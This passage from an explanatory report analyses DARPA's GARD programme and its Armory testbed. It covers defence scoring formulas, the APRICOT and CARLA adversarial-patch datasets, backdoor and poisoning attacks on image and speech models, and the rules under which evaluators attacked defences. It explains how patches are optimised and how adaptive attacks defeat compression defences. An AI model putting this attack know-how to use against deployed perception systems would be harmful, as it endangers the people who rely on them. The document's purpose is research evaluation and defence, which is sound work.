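| Poisoning | Traffic signs, small photographs, aerial images, spoken commands | Filters that remove suspicious training data | Attack success rate |

The first stable release, in 2020, had four scenarios: overhead scenes, speakers, video and poisoned traffic signs. Later that year the developers added speech recognition, So2Sat, and object detection with xView and APRICOT. DAPRICOT followed in 2021. Around the start of 2022, they added street scenes and single-pedestrian videos from CARLA, a driving simulator. During 2022 they added more poisoning attacks, overhead scenes from CARLA, tracking of several pedestrians at once, and speech attacks that reverse the meaning of a sentence.

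Armory's release notes link the 0.15 versions of 2022 to evaluation 5 and the 0.16 versions to evaluation 6. Evaluation 8 came with version 0.19.0 in October 2023. Eight evaluations in about four years fits DARPA's plan to hold reviews twice a year.

The solicitation listed white-box attacks only in phase 3, but in June 2020 the overhead-scene and speaker scenarios already called for black-box, white-box and adaptive attacks. At least on paper, then, the first defences had to face attackers who knew the whole model. However, a single perturbation had to work on every input, because the developers wanted to imitate a physical attack, where someone prints a pattern without knowing exactly what the camera will see. By July 2021 the video scenario let the attacker tailor a perturbation to each clip, on the reasoning that the attacker might have made the video.

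The speaker test also differed from DARPA's plan, which called for 20 speakers with the same accent and language. It used 40 speakers, 20 men and 20 women, with eight minutes of audio each. A model could therefore use the difference between male and female voices to narrow down who was speaking.

In the multi-sensor scenarios, results could depend strongly on which sensors' data the attacker could alter. In the January 2022 results, from version 0.14.2, a medium-sized patch reduced a camera-only detector's average precision from 0.48 to 0.24. With an added depth sensor, the drop was only from 0.58 to 0.56, but the attacker could alter only the camera image, and each figure is based on 10 images. Later that year the developers let the attacker alter the depth data too. On 20 test images in version 0.15.4, a patch attack then reduced the two-sensor detector's average precision from 0.90 to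 0.50. The images and the attack had also changed, so access to the depth data may not explain all of the difference. On So2Sat, a second sensor gave no protection even when the attacker altered only one. In tests of 1,000 images with version 0.13.3, a patch on 5 per cent of either the radar or the optical image reduced accuracy from 58.3 per cent to zero.

### What the baselines recovered

A perfect defence can achieve a DIBD of at most 1/b, where b is the share of lost accuracy that the baseline recovers. Armory's tables list neither b nor 1/b, so the table below gives both, calculated from N, P and B, for seven image tests and two video tests. The underlying figures come from the repository and from Armory's *xView Object Detection Baseline Evaluation* (2021), *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* and *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation*. Scene classification uses accuracy,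 and the other tasks use their own scores from 0 to 1.

| Task and attack | Version | Test size | N | P | B | b | Highest DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESISC-45, perturbation | Before 0.10 | Not given | 0.93 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 2.6 |
| RESISC-45, patch | Before 0.10 | Not given | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.21 | −0.03 | None |
| xView, PGD patch, 75 pixels wide | 0.13.3 | 100 images | 0.284 | 0.071 | 0.094 | 0.11 | 9.3 |
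| xView, DPatch, 75 pixels wide | 0.13.3 | 100 images | 0.284 | 0.184 | 0.146 | −0.38 | None |
| CARLA street, camera only, DPatch | 0.15.4 | 20 images | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −1.14 | None |
| CARLA street, camera and depth, DPatch | 0.15.4 | 20 images | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| CARLA street, camera and depth, Adversarial Patch | 0.15.4 | 20 images | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 | 5.7 |
| CARLA, one pedestrian | 0.15.4 | 20 videos | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 18.5 |
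| CARLA, several pedestrians, DPatch | 0.18.0 | 10 videos | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.29 | −1.50 | None |

"None" means that the baseline did worse than no defence. B − P is then negative, so DIBD no longer measures improvement. DIBD also cannot be calculated for So2Sat, because accuracy under attack was still zero with JPEG compression and the formula would divide by zero.

The two RESISC-45 rows share a model and a baseline. A defence that restored accuracy to 80 per cent under either attack would have a similar DFOM against the perturbation (0.85) and the patch (0.81), but its DIBD would be 2.2 against the perturbation and −28.5 against the patch.

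Small test sets add uncertainty. In the single-pedestrian scenario, the ceiling on the 20 test videos is 18.5, above the Phase 2 video target of 10. On the 20 development videos, which Armory supplied for teams to practise on, b is 0.12 and the ceiling is 8.2, so no defence could meet the target.

The clearest problems are in action recognition, where the tables for version 0.13.3 cover 15 attack settings with 100 clips each. In five, video compression does no better than no defence. In six, the highest possible DIBD is below 5, and in the remaining four it is between 31 and 92. A perfect defence could therefore meet the Phase 2 target of 10 in only four settings, and the Phase 3 target of more than 100 in none. In the most favourable setting, a system that classified every clip correctly would score exactly 100.

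In some settings, even the Phase 1 target of 1.3 is out of reach. Frame saliency attacks alter the frames that matter most to the classifier. When one version of the attack was limited to very small changes, accuracy was zero without a defence and 81 per cent with compression, so the highest possible result was 1.1. When the changes could be almost four times as large, accuracy with compression was only 23 per cent and the highest possible result rose to 4.

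### One speech defence, six scores

The speech recognition results show how much a score can depend on the choice of attack. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives word error rates under PGD attacks for DeepSpeech 2, a network that turns recordings into text. The tests used Armory version 0.13.3 and 100 LibriSpeech clips per setting. The word error rate is the number of words the system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words the speaker said. To apply DARPA's formulas, accuracy can be taken as 1 minus this rate. Accuracy can be negative, because the error rate exceeds 1 if the system inserts enough extra words.

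An untargeted attacker is satisfied with any wrong transcript, while the targeted attacker here wants a random phrase of about the same length. The decibel figure is the ratio of speech to added noise, so at 20 dB the speech is 100 times as powerful as the noise, and at 40 dB it is 10,000 times as powerful. The last two columns give the scores of an imaginary defence that reaches an accuracy of 0.80 in every case:

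| PGD attack | P | B (MP3 compression) | DFOM at M = 0.80 | DIBD at M = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, 20 dB | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.72 | −3.7 |
| Untargeted, 30 dB | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.72 | −6.5 |
| Untargeted, 40 dB | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 | −4.3 |
| Targeted, 20 dB | −0.03 | −0.01 | 0.90 | 41.5 |
| Targeted, 30 dB | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 27.3 |
| Targeted, 40 dB | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.88 | 17.0 |

Under the untargeted attack at 20 dB, the error rate is 0.46 without a defence and 0.53 with MP3 compression. B − P is therefore −0.07, so DIBD gives worse defences higher scores. A perfect defence would score −5.1. One that lowered accuracy to 0.40, worse than both the baseline and no defence, would score 2.0 and pass the Phase 1 DIBD target.

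The targeted attack at the same noise level raises the error rate to 1.03 without a defence and 1.01 with compression. B − P is now 0.02, so the imaginary defence has a DIBD of about 40. With a DFOM of 0.90, it meets both Phase 2 targets for sound. The DIBD is this high mostly because MP3 compression did so little. Armory rounds error rates to two decimal places, so the true gap could be from 0.01 to 0.03 and the true DIBD from 28 to 83. Even a perfect defence would score 46, which is still below the Phase 3 target of 100.

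The table also suggests that the untargeted attack was weak. Any successful targeted attack also produces a wrong transcript, so an untargeted attacker could have used the targeted method. That method brought accuracy below zero, while the untargeted one left it at 0.54. Allowing ten times as much noise power, from 30 dB to 20 dB, did not lower the undefended system's accuracy. The clips or settings may have differed between the two kinds of attack, since the error rates with no attack were 0.10 and 0.11, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap. Evaluators who used the untargeted figures would have overestimated the undefended system's robustness.

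### Compression instead of adversarial training

Nearly all the baseline defences Armory lists for evasion attacks are forms of compression, rather than the adversarial training DARPA had suggested. JPEG, MP3 and video compression discard detail that people hardly notice, which is meant to remove the attacker's changes too.

The developers had practical reasons to choose compression, which works with almost any model and, unlike adversarial training, needs no retraining. Adversarial training can be adapted to detectors that face patches, but this takes extra work. *REAP* (Hingun, 2023), a benchmark of realistic patches, used an adapted form as the baseline defence for object detectors.

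JPEG compression offers little defence against patches. The patch in DAPRICOT photographs is meant to make a detector report an object that is not there. Armory's *Dapricot Baseline Evaluation*, run on 100 images with version 0.13.3, reports a success rate of 99 per cent for the strongest attack, both with and without JPEG compression. For another attack, compression raised the rate from 56 to 61 per cent.

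The JPEG compression defence also made tracking worse when there was no attack. In the multi-pedestrian test videos, it lowered the tracking score from 0.49 to 0.37, a larger drop than the DPatch attack caused on the undefended tracker, which still scored 0.41.

DARPA had wanted compression to be a uniform baseline, but the developers set JPEG quality to 50 for RESISC-45 and to 10, a much harsher setting, for APRICOT. In both cases they tested the baseline against attacks that did not account for the compression. The 40 per cent accuracy on RESISC-45 therefore probably overstates the baseline's robustness, and an evaluator who tested a new defence with an adaptive attack would hold it to a stricter standard than the baseline.

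In some scenarios, Armory's developers could not test the baseline defence against the strongest attack. Adversarial Patch needs to calculate how a change in each pixel affects the final output, and Armory's JPEG code blocked that calculation. For camera-only detectors in CARLA, the developers therefore reported defended results only under the weaker DPatch. In Armory's results for overhead scenes with version 0.18.1, on 20 development images, DPatch lowered the undefended detector's average precision from 0.78 to 0.69, while Adversarial Patch lowered it to 0.01. Without B for Adversarial Patch, nobody could compute a DIBD for the attack that mattered more. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* has the same gap for trackers of several pedestrians.

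### Measures other than accuracy

DARPA defined its ratios in terms of accuracy, but many of the scenarios did not produce a single answer that could be marked right or wrong. An object detector can miss a real car, report a car that is not there or label a car as a pedestrian. Average precision combines such errors into one number between 0 and 1. For CARLA, the developers also recorded the shares of real objects that the detector missed, mislabelled and labelled correctly (the true positive rate), and the number of false objects per image, which they called hallucinations.

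A defence can look helpful by one of these measures and harmful by another. In one overhead test with version 0.18.1, a patch attack on 25 images reduced the average precision of the undefended two-sensor detector to 0.20 and that of the defended one to 0.05. The defence was probably a network designed to combine the sensors more robustly, which the developers had added in version 0.14.2. But the defended detector correctly found 46 per cent of the real objects, compared with 30 per cent for the undefended one, and reported fewer false ones. The defence's DFOM is −0.26 when calculated from average precision and 0.29 when calculated from the share of real objects found.

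A combined score can hide which part of a tracker an attack damaged. The score for tracking several pedestrians, HOTA, is the geometric mean of how well the system detects people and how well it keeps following the same person, averaged over several levels of strictness. On 20 development videos with version 0.18.0, a patch lowered HOTA from 0.59 to 0.29. Detection fell from 0.55 to 0.15, while the ability to follow a person fell only from 0.64 to 0.58. A defence for this system would have to restore detection.

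For speech, the word error rate misses attacks that change few words but reverse the meaning. If the speaker says "he is a good person" and the transcript has "bad" instead of "good", the error rate is only 0.2. In version 0.15 the developers therefore added a test of whether the transcript still follows from what the speaker said. Under a targeted PGD attack on 100 clips with version 0.15.2, this held for the following shares of transcripts:

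| Noise level | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, MP3 compression | Highest DIBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 95% | 1% | 2% | 94 |
| 30 dB | 95% | 4% | 19% | 6.1 |
| 40 dB | 95% | 43% | 66% | 2.3 |

MP3 compression helps somewhat, especially against quiet noise. But the highest possible DIBD falls from 94 to 2.3 as the noise gets quieter, so evaluators could have made the Phase 2 sound target of 10 possible or impossible to meet by choosing a different noise level.

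### Poisoning

Ordinary accuracy is even less informative for backdoors, because an effective backdoor leaves it almost unchanged. The traffic-sign dataset has 43 classes. If they were equally large, a trigger that made the model misread every sign in one class would lower overall accuracy by only about 2 points, and DFOM would then divide by a difference of 0.02. Armory's *Poisoning* (2022) therefore includes the attack success rate, the share of triggered examples from the chosen class that the model assigns to the attacker's target class.

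The May version of Armory's *Poisoning* (2022) covered three kinds of attack. In a dirty-label backdoor, the attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them the wrong label. In a clean-label backdoor, the labels stay correct and the attacker subtly alters the images so that the model relies on the trigger. The third, Witches' Brew, needs no trigger and targets a few test images chosen in advance. By October the developers had added a fourth, Sleeper Agent, in which the attacker hides the trigger during training and reveals it only when using the finished model.

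Most of the baseline defences try to filter poisoned examples out of the training data. Armory also included two controls that the evasion scenarios lacked. A "perfect filter" removes exactly the poisoned examples, which only the evaluator can do, and shows the best result filtering could give. The other control removes examples at random, and any real filter should outperform it. The gap between a real filter and the perfect one shows how much room for improvement remains. Together, the two controls would have made a sounder scale than DIBD, which compares a defence only with another defence that may not work.

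The repository's results page for Witches' Brew on traffic signs contains only the words "Coming soon". *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, tested the same attack on CIFAR-10. The attack succeeded 45 per cent of the time against the ResNet-18 network, 25 per cent against MobileNetV2 and 8 per cent against VGG11. A defence tested on VGG11 would have very little to recover. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification*, by Thebaud, Joshi and colleagues (2026), tested a filter on spoken commands with 10 per cent poisoning. The filter lowered attack success from 99.75 to 0.25 per cent. If success rates take the place of accuracy, and the attack never succeeds without poison, that is a DFOM of 0.997, well above the Phase 3 image and sound targets. The result does not show how well the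 filter would work against poison designed to get past it.

The size of a poisoning attack is also easy to misread, because the "fraction_poisoned" setting in Armory's configuration files refers to a share of one class for dirty-label backdoors but a share of the whole dataset for Witches' Brew. On a dataset with ten classes of equal size, a value of 0.05 means 0.5 per cent of all images for a dirty-label backdoor and 5 per cent for Witches' Brew.

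GARD's poisoning group added measures of fairness because a filter can remove the poison and still damage the model by discarding unusual but genuine examples. A separate network divides each class into typical and untypical examples. Evaluators compare how often the filter removes each kind and how often the final model gets each kind right, differences that DFOM and DIBD do not measure. A filter that discards 2 per cent of typical stop signs and 30 per cent of untypical ones, perhaps those in snow, would score badly on fairness even if it stopped every attack.

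### Whether any team met the targets

The public record does not show whether any team met the phase targets. The repository has 21 pages of results, but they are in a folder for baselines and are named after datasets and scenarios, not teams or defences. The tables for speech, video, detection and tracking have no DFOM or DIBD values, even for the baselines.

Teams could use the testbed without publishing their code or results. A configuration file could load a team's defence from a private code repository, and from 2020 users could choose to send the results to a database. Evaluators may well have kept a full set of scores for DARPA's reviews. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed* reproduces a later notice that reserves this version for GARD's own teams and directs everyone else to a successor.

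An outsider with the code for one of the defences could in principle rerun an old configuration and calculate the defence's DFOM. That score might not match the official one, because the public files do not show which attacks the evaluators finally used against each defence.

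## Public datasets of physical attacks

DARPA wanted a physical test in every phase, but most of Armory's attacks are purely digital. The closest public equivalents to a physical test are APRICOT, a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches, and several later datasets of scenes with a blank space for a new patch. APRICOT's attacks date from 2019 and cannot be adapted to new defences. The later datasets allow new attacks, but they use software to simulate the printing and, in most cases, the camera.

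### Why a printed patch is a different test

An attacker who prints a patch cannot set the exact pixel values that reach the network, as one who edits an image file can. Printers shift colours, shade darkens the paper, card bends, and a square looks narrower when photographed from one side. Distance also removes fine detail. A typical APRICOT patch covers about 2 per cent of its photograph. If a detector shrinks the photograph to 800 by 600 pixels, the patch is about 98 pixels wide, although its designers may have designed it at 600 by 600.

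*Physical Adversarial Attacks vs The Sim-to-Real Gap*, a blog post by Two Six Technologies, the company behind Armory, describes two physical attacks that failed. For the first, a researcher wrote a program that added simulated two-inch squares of coloured duct tape to a picture of a person until a detector stopped finding the person. The design did not work when recreated on an outfit with about 70 squares of real tape, because the simulation had shown every square facing the camera in even light, whereas real tape follows the shape of the body and lies partly in shadow. The second attack used larger pieces made from cardboard and face masks, and failed because they did not stay facing the camera.

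Digital tests can exaggerate the danger of adversarial attacks. *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022), a GARD-funded paper from Intel and MITRE, calls common digital attacks "often too powerful" because their changes bypass the effects of lighting, weather and the camera lens.

A defence can also do better in digital tests than against physical patches. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared defences on 540 phone pictures of printed patches, taken at five light levels, distances of 3 to 9 metres and angles of up to 90 degrees to either side. Defences that had done well on digital patches generally did well on the printed ones too, but one of them, PAD, fell behind many of the others because it tended to mistake people for patches.

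### How MITRE made APRICOT

Each patch in *APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is meant to make an object detector report something that is not there. The MITRE team chose ten target objects, including an apple, a clock, a suitcase and a person, all of which are categories in COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs. For each target, the team designed a square and a circular patch against each of three detectors (Faster R-CNN, SSD and RetinaNet), making 60 patches.

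To find patterns that would survive being photographed, the team used a method called Expectation over Transformation. It searches for the patch p that minimises

the average, over x and t, of L(f(t(x, p)), y′).

Here x is a random background picture, and t is a random position, rotation and size for the patch. The detector is f, the object the attacker wants it to report is y′, and L measures how far the detector's output is from y′. The team ran 500 steps for each patch, with every rotation and with sizes from 5 to 50 per cent of the picture. They did not simulate the slant of a patch seen from the side.

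They then printed the patches 10 inches across on matte card. In the summer of 2019, before GARD's defence teams started work, 20 volunteers took three patches each and photographed them with their phones in at least five public places. They varied the distance, angle and setting, indoors and out. This produced 1,011 photographs, 10 to 42 of each patch. About a quarter show the card bent. Most show the patch at an angle, but only 1.5 per cent at more than 45 degrees, so the set provides little evidence about steep views.

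### How often the printed patches worked

Braunegg and colleagues counted a patch as successful if the detector reported an object there with at least 30 per cent confidence. They counted targeted successes, where the detector named the intended object, separately. For comparison, they also pasted the patches digitally into COCO photographs. These are the success rates when each detector faced the patches designed for it:

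| Detector | Any object, digital | Any object, photographed | Intended object, digital | Intended object, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | 43% | 50% | 17% |
| SSD | 70% | 20% | 23% | 6% |
| RetinaNet | 78% | 29% | 39% | 3% |

Patch size, as well as printing and photography, seems to have contributed to the drop. The digital patches covered 5 to 25 per cent of the picture, far more than most of the photographed ones. Among patches that covered less than 10 per cent, Faster R-CNN named the intended object in 7 per cent of digital pictures and 15 per cent of photographs, so patch size seems to explain the fall in targeted success for that detector. The rate for any object still fell from 80 to 41 per cent, so something about the real scenes weakened the attack.

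The attack's success rate depended more on which detector was used than on whether the attacker had known the detector in advance. Faster R-CNN reported a false object on 33 to 43 per cent of the photographed patches, whichever detector the patches were designed for, and SSD did so on 15 to 20 per cent. Patches designed for SSD worked about twice as often on Faster R-CNN as on SSD.

Some of the untargeted successes may have little to do with the adversarial pattern. Detectors often mistook round patches for frisbees or doughnuts and square ones for televisions or books. Every photograph contains an adversarial patch, so the dataset has no plain coloured discs or squares for comparison.

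### Finding the patches

A patch that works from many distances and angles has to be conspicuous, so Braunegg and colleagues tested whether such patches are also easy to detect. They pasted artificial patches onto ordinary photographs and trained a detector to find both the patches and everyday objects. It found 98 per cent of the printed patches in APRICOT's test photographs, with an average precision of 0.94.

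But a second detector, trained on patches of random noise, performed almost identically. Its training data included no adversarial patterns, so it must have relied on shape, colour and texture. Such a defence may fail against a patch that looks like an ordinary poster. Braunegg and colleagues warned that an attacker could match a patch's colours to natural scenes, or use full knowledge of the patch detector to evade it.

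They also tried methods that need no examples of patches. One compresses each small region of a picture, reconstructs it and measures the error, which is large for unfamiliar patterns. It detected patches fairly well but also wrongly flagged leaves. The team said that none of these methods should be considered the solution.

### Why APRICOT makes a weak milestone

APRICOT cannot be used to test a new defence against an attack designed to defeat it. The MITRE team calculated every patch against an undefended detector in 2019, and the photographs are fixed. A sample configuration in Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* labels the APRICOT attack as white-box, which is true of the original detector but not of any defence added since. On APRICOT, GARD's measure of accuracy under attack with the new defence (M) therefore always comes from a fixed attack.

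The attacks also succeed too rarely to leave a defence much to correct. RetinaNet detected the attacker's intended object in 3 per cent, or about ten, of the 336 photographs of patches designed for it. If evaluators based the DFOM on targeted success, each of those photographs would be worth a tenth of the score, and a defence would have to correct all ten to reach the Phase 3 target of 0.95. With Faster R-CNN, evaluators would have about 58 photographs.

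Accuracy with no attack (N) is also hard to measure, because nobody photographed the same scenes without the patch. Evaluators have to take N from other pictures, which may be easier or harder. The original release labelled only the patches, but the version in Armory adds labels for everyday objects. *Segment and Complete* (2021) supplied exact outlines of the patches, which help researchers test defences that cut a patch out of the picture.

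### Green screens for fresh patches

In Dynamic APRICOT (DAPRICOT), the evaluator supplies the attack. Each picture shows a blank green rectangle, diamond or octagon where the patch will go. The 1,215 pictures cover 15 scenes, with each shape shown at three distances, three heights and three camera angles. Armory groups the pictures in threes, with one from each camera angle.

Every scene comes with lighting data, which software uses to estimate how the local light would change the patch's colours. The software then corrects the colours and pastes the patch over the green area. An attacker can therefore calculate a new patch for any detector, with any defence in place. The strongest newly calculated attack in Armory's baseline tests succeeded 99 per cent of the time, compared with at most 17 per cent for APRICOT. However, that attacker knows the exact picture in advance, unlike someone who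 puts up a poster.

Unlike APRICOT, Dynamic APRICOT does not use printed patches, and its images may not be photographs. Armory's documentation mentions "natural lighting", which suggests photographs of real green screens, but it uses the same words for scenes that are certainly simulated. Liu and colleagues say that Dynamic APRICOT comes from the CARLA simulator. They are probably right, since two of them also worked on the paper that introduced the dataset, and that paper's title includes "simulated environments". In its 2021 announcement, DARPA said that APRICOT lets users "project things in 3D", which does not fit a collection of finished photographs and may refer to Dynamic APRICOT.

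Liu and colleagues compared how realistic the inserted patches look. A patch pasted straight into a shaded street has no shadow on it, so it clearly looks out of place. Dynamic APRICOT's colour correction helps, but the patch still looks slightly wrong. A defence might learn to detect such flaws, which a printed patch would not have.

### Simulated streets and moving cameras

The later CARLA sets extended the green screens to other tasks. All the sets are small, apart from the two versions of APRICOT:

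| Dataset | Task | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| APRICOT | Detecting objects | 138 photographs | 873 photographs |
| Dynamic APRICOT | Detecting objects | 81 groups of three pictures | 324 groups of three |
| CARLA street | Detecting vehicles and pedestrians | 31 pictures | 30 pictures, 20 in later runs |
| CARLA overhead | Detecting objects from above | 20 pictures in baseline runs | 15 pictures in baseline runs |
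| CARLA, one pedestrian | Tracking | 20 videos | 20 videos |
| CARLA, several pedestrians | Tracking | 20 videos | 10 videos in baseline runs |

A simulator can produce almost unlimited images, so the CARLA datasets are probably small because the attacks take a lot of computation. Armory's baseline attacks on the detectors take 1,000 or 2,000 steps to design a patch.

In the first street test set, the green screen filled at most 1 per cent of the picture, half the typical share in APRICOT. For tracking, the attacker has to use the same pattern in every frame of a video, as with a real poster, even though the camera may move.

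The street and overhead sets also include depth data, which gives the distance to each point. The camera and the depth sensor have exactly the same viewpoint, which is hard to arrange with real equipment. The attacks on depth are less realistic than those on colour. Armory's baseline attacks on street scenes could change the apparent distance by up to 3 metres. Ink on a flat poster cannot do that, so a real attacker would need to build a shaped object or interfere with the sensor. One overhead test limited the change to 3 centimetres, which is much easier to imagine a physical object producing.

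Simulation makes it easy to change one condition at a time. In one of Liu and colleagues' demonstrations, a defence removed an adversarial patch by blanking out everything that stayed still in a video. It worked with a fixed camera but failed when the camera moved slightly. Another defence, which looked for unnatural colours and textures, found the patch in a low-resolution picture but mislocated it in a sharper one. Liu and colleagues show sample pictures of these failures but give no failure rates. Still, the failure caused by camera movement would have been easy to miss in a collection of still photographs.

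Simulation also helps attackers. A patch calculated from one tracking video worked poorly elsewhere, but one calculated from ten varied videos worked much better. Researchers can also use simulation to try attacks that would be expensive to build. Liu and colleagues covered a simulated Tesla with an adversarial pattern that made a detector classify the car as an orange.

Their tool can apply a pattern to an object inside CARLA, so that the simulator adds shadows and reflections as it does for everything else. By contrast, GARD's seventh evaluation only pasted patches into finished pictures, according to *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). This was probably because CARLA does not supply the pixel-by-pixel calculation that PGD relies on.

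The 2024 paper's tests of patches rendered inside the CARLA simulator used 20 scenes built to resemble GARD's, because the released data lacked the information needed to rebuild the originals. Outsiders can therefore add new patches to GARD's images but cannot move the camera or change the weather.

### Later use outside the programme

MITRE still offers the *APRICOT* photographs for download, and researchers outside GARD still use them. In *DisPatch* (2025), Ma, Aldeen and colleagues tested a defence on the 873 test photographs. The defence redraws the whole picture with an image generator, compares the result with the original and replaces the areas that changed most. Detectors with this defence still reported a false object on 24.8 per cent of the patches.

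That number is hard to judge without the undefended rate for the same detectors. With no defence, the rate across all patches in MITRE's tests was 17 per cent for SSD and 38 per cent for Faster R-CNN. Ma and colleagues also considered attackers who know how the defence works, but testing against such attackers requires new patches, which APRICOT cannot provide.

The CARLA and Dynamic APRICOT sets seem to have been used less outside the programme, although other researchers have adopted the same approach. *PADetBench* (2024) uses CARLA to compare physical attacks under equal conditions, arguing that the field cannot measure its progress without such comparisons. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) finds that the shortage of patch datasets, which APRICOT was meant to relieve, still holds back work on defences, and that several researchers have built their own.

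Researchers could test defences with patches that are both real and adaptive by printing a new attack for each defence, but they still avoid the work this takes. *ARMOR* (2026) tested a defence for detectors that look for cars from the air, using printed patches on car roofs. The patches cut an undefended detector's average confidence from 0.83 to 0.01, while the defended detector's fell only from 0.92 to 0.75. However, these were transfer attacks, which were not designed against the new defence. For larger patches on the ground around a car, the researchers reused an existing patch because optimising one against the defence would have taken over 600 times as much computation as for a roof patch.

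## Who attacked the defences, and under what rules

Researchers who publish a defence usually run the attacks on it themselves, and they have little incentive to find one that works. DARPA had people outside GARD's defence teams test the defences instead, but limited them to already published attacks.

### The division of labour

The Government Evaluator designed and ran the tests, and DARPA assigned the testbed team to provide reference attacks for every scenario. The government was to choose a set of published attacks at the start of the programme and revise it before evaluations. The testbed team also built the baseline defences, so its work affected P, B and M, the three accuracies under attack.

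Defence teams could comment on the proposed scenarios and attacks, and DARPA promised them "ample notice" before each evaluation. They also had to identify the breaking points of their own algorithms, so they had some duty to attack their own work. Even so, the order of events favoured the defenders, because they could study the expected attacks before finishing their defences. A real attacker can wait until a defence is finished, study it, and then decide how to get round it.

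The Evaluator was probably MITRE, though this is an inference. DARPA did not name the Evaluator in the solicitation, and did not call MITRE the Evaluator in its 2021 announcement of the public tools. In that announcement, however, DARPA credited MITRE with scenarios used in Armory, and devising scenarios was the Evaluator's job. MITRE also manages federally funded research centres, which often do independent testing for US agencies.

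GARD does not seem to have had a red team in the usual sense of a group that plays the adversary and may use or invent any method that works. Neither the solicitation nor the 2021 announcement mentions one. The testbed team and the Evaluator came closest, but they had less freedom.

### Published attacks only

DARPA barred every funded team from inventing attacks, including the team that built the testbed. The Evaluator was not one of these teams, but DARPA also wrote that GARD would "rely exclusively on published attacks" to develop and evaluate defences, a rule that applied to evaluations no matter who ran them.

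DARPA did not explain the rule. It may have wanted to spend its money on defence, and a common set of attacks also makes teams easier to compare. It foresaw that the literature might not supply enough attacks for some projects, and promised to renegotiate the work if that happened. This was a real possibility for sound, where DARPA knew of no physical attacks.

How much the rule restricted evaluators depends on what counts as a published attack. On a narrow reading, they could run an attack only as its inventors had described it, perhaps with different settings. On a broad reading, they could also adapt any public method to the defence they were testing, for example by running PGD through a defender's blurring filter.

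Some evidence supports the broad reading. A white-box attacker knows the full details of the machine learning system, which would normally include its defence. DARPA also told the testbed team to adapt published attacks as necessary, and Armory's scenario pages list adaptive attacks for image classification and speaker identification.

DARPA asked the testbed team to adapt attacks to the scenarios, for instance to the physical world or to black-box conditions, but did not mention adapting them to individual defences. The customised attacks on Armory's pages match this description. For the simulated street scenes, the developers modified two published patch attacks to fit the patch to the green screen in each picture. They could do this once and use the result against every team. Tailoring an attack to each defence takes much more work. With eight teams and ten scenarios, it could require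 80 attacks instead of ten.

Evaluators could not count on outsiders to do that work. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that academics rarely treat breaking a single defence as a research contribution. Researchers therefore tend to look for a weakness that many defences share, and break eight or more in one paper. A new GARD defence would seldom have had a published attack of its own, so on the narrow reading it might never have faced an adaptive attacker.

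The public documents do not show which reading the evaluators followed. The rules allowed adaptive attacks in at least two scenarios, but the documents do not show that anyone wrote one for each funded defence. DARPA clearly knew the risk, and said in its 2021 announcement that researchers often expect a defence to work against many attacks, then find that even minor deviations defeat it.

### What each reading does to the scores

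If a system gets credit for an input only when it withstands every attack the evaluator is allowed to use, allowing another attack can lower M, the accuracy with the new defence, but cannot raise it. Any measured M is therefore an upper limit on the system's accuracy against an attacker who can use any method. The narrow reading gives a looser limit than the broad one.

The difference can be very large. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, retested a published defence based on JPEG compression, the method that Armory's developers used as their baseline for most image tests. An attack that ignored the defence left accuracy at 74 per cent. One that accounted for it reduced accuracy to 1 per cent. If N is 95 per cent and P is zero, the scores are:

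| | Attack ignores the defence | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with compression | 74% | 1% |
| DFOM, if compression is the new defence | 0.78 | 0.01 |
| Highest possible DIBD, if compression is the baseline | 1.3 | 95 |

In the first column, compression would meet the Phase 2 DFOM target as a new defence, but as a baseline it makes the Phase 3 image target of 3 impossible to reach. In the second column, it would meet no target as a new defence, and as a baseline it leaves the target of 3 easy to reach. A stricter rule on attacks would have made the DFOM targets harder to meet, but it could have made some of DARPA's improbable DIBD targets attainable. Armory's compression baselines for aerial photographs and APRICOT belong in the first column.

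These figures are approximate because Pintor and colleagues used 100 images, so each image counts for 1 per cent, and one more correct answer would halve the ceiling of 95. Their model also had an extra layer that distorted its output scores, and the stronger attack accounted for both that layer and the compression.

Evaluators who followed the narrow reading could still have chosen the strongest published attacks. This would have made M more reliable, but not as reliable as attacks designed for each defence would have made it. One defence that combined several networks had kept 48 per cent accuracy under a PGD attack of only ten steps. AutoPGD, a published version that adjusts its own step size, reduced this to zero without any tailoring. But against a defence that makes the network's gradients noisy, the better of two AutoPGD variants left accuracy at 28 per cent, while a tailored attack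 reduced it to 9 per cent.

### Google's practice defences

GARD also tried to make researchers better at attacking their own work. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and Alexey Kurakin of Google wrote a self-study course in which learners practise attacking simple defences. DARPA released the course with the rest of GARD's tools in 2021 and called these defences "test dummies". Each represents a common defence idea and has a known weakness. According to Carlini and colleagues, they are published defences rewritten to be as simple and easy to analyse as possible.

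Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* describes the course as a way to learn common approaches to defence. In DARPA's announcement, Draper said more specifically that he wanted researchers to understand how their ideas really work and to avoid common mistakes in testing them.

Defensive distillation, a published defence that Pintor and colleagues retested, illustrates such a mistake. The defence trains a network to be extremely confident in its answers. Suppose the network gives "tank" a raw score of 200 and "bus" a score of 0. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities, and the probability of "tank" is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1. If the attacker finds a change that lowers the score for "tank" to 150, the stored probability is still exactly 1. PGD looks for changes that reduce this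 probability, so it has no direction to follow.

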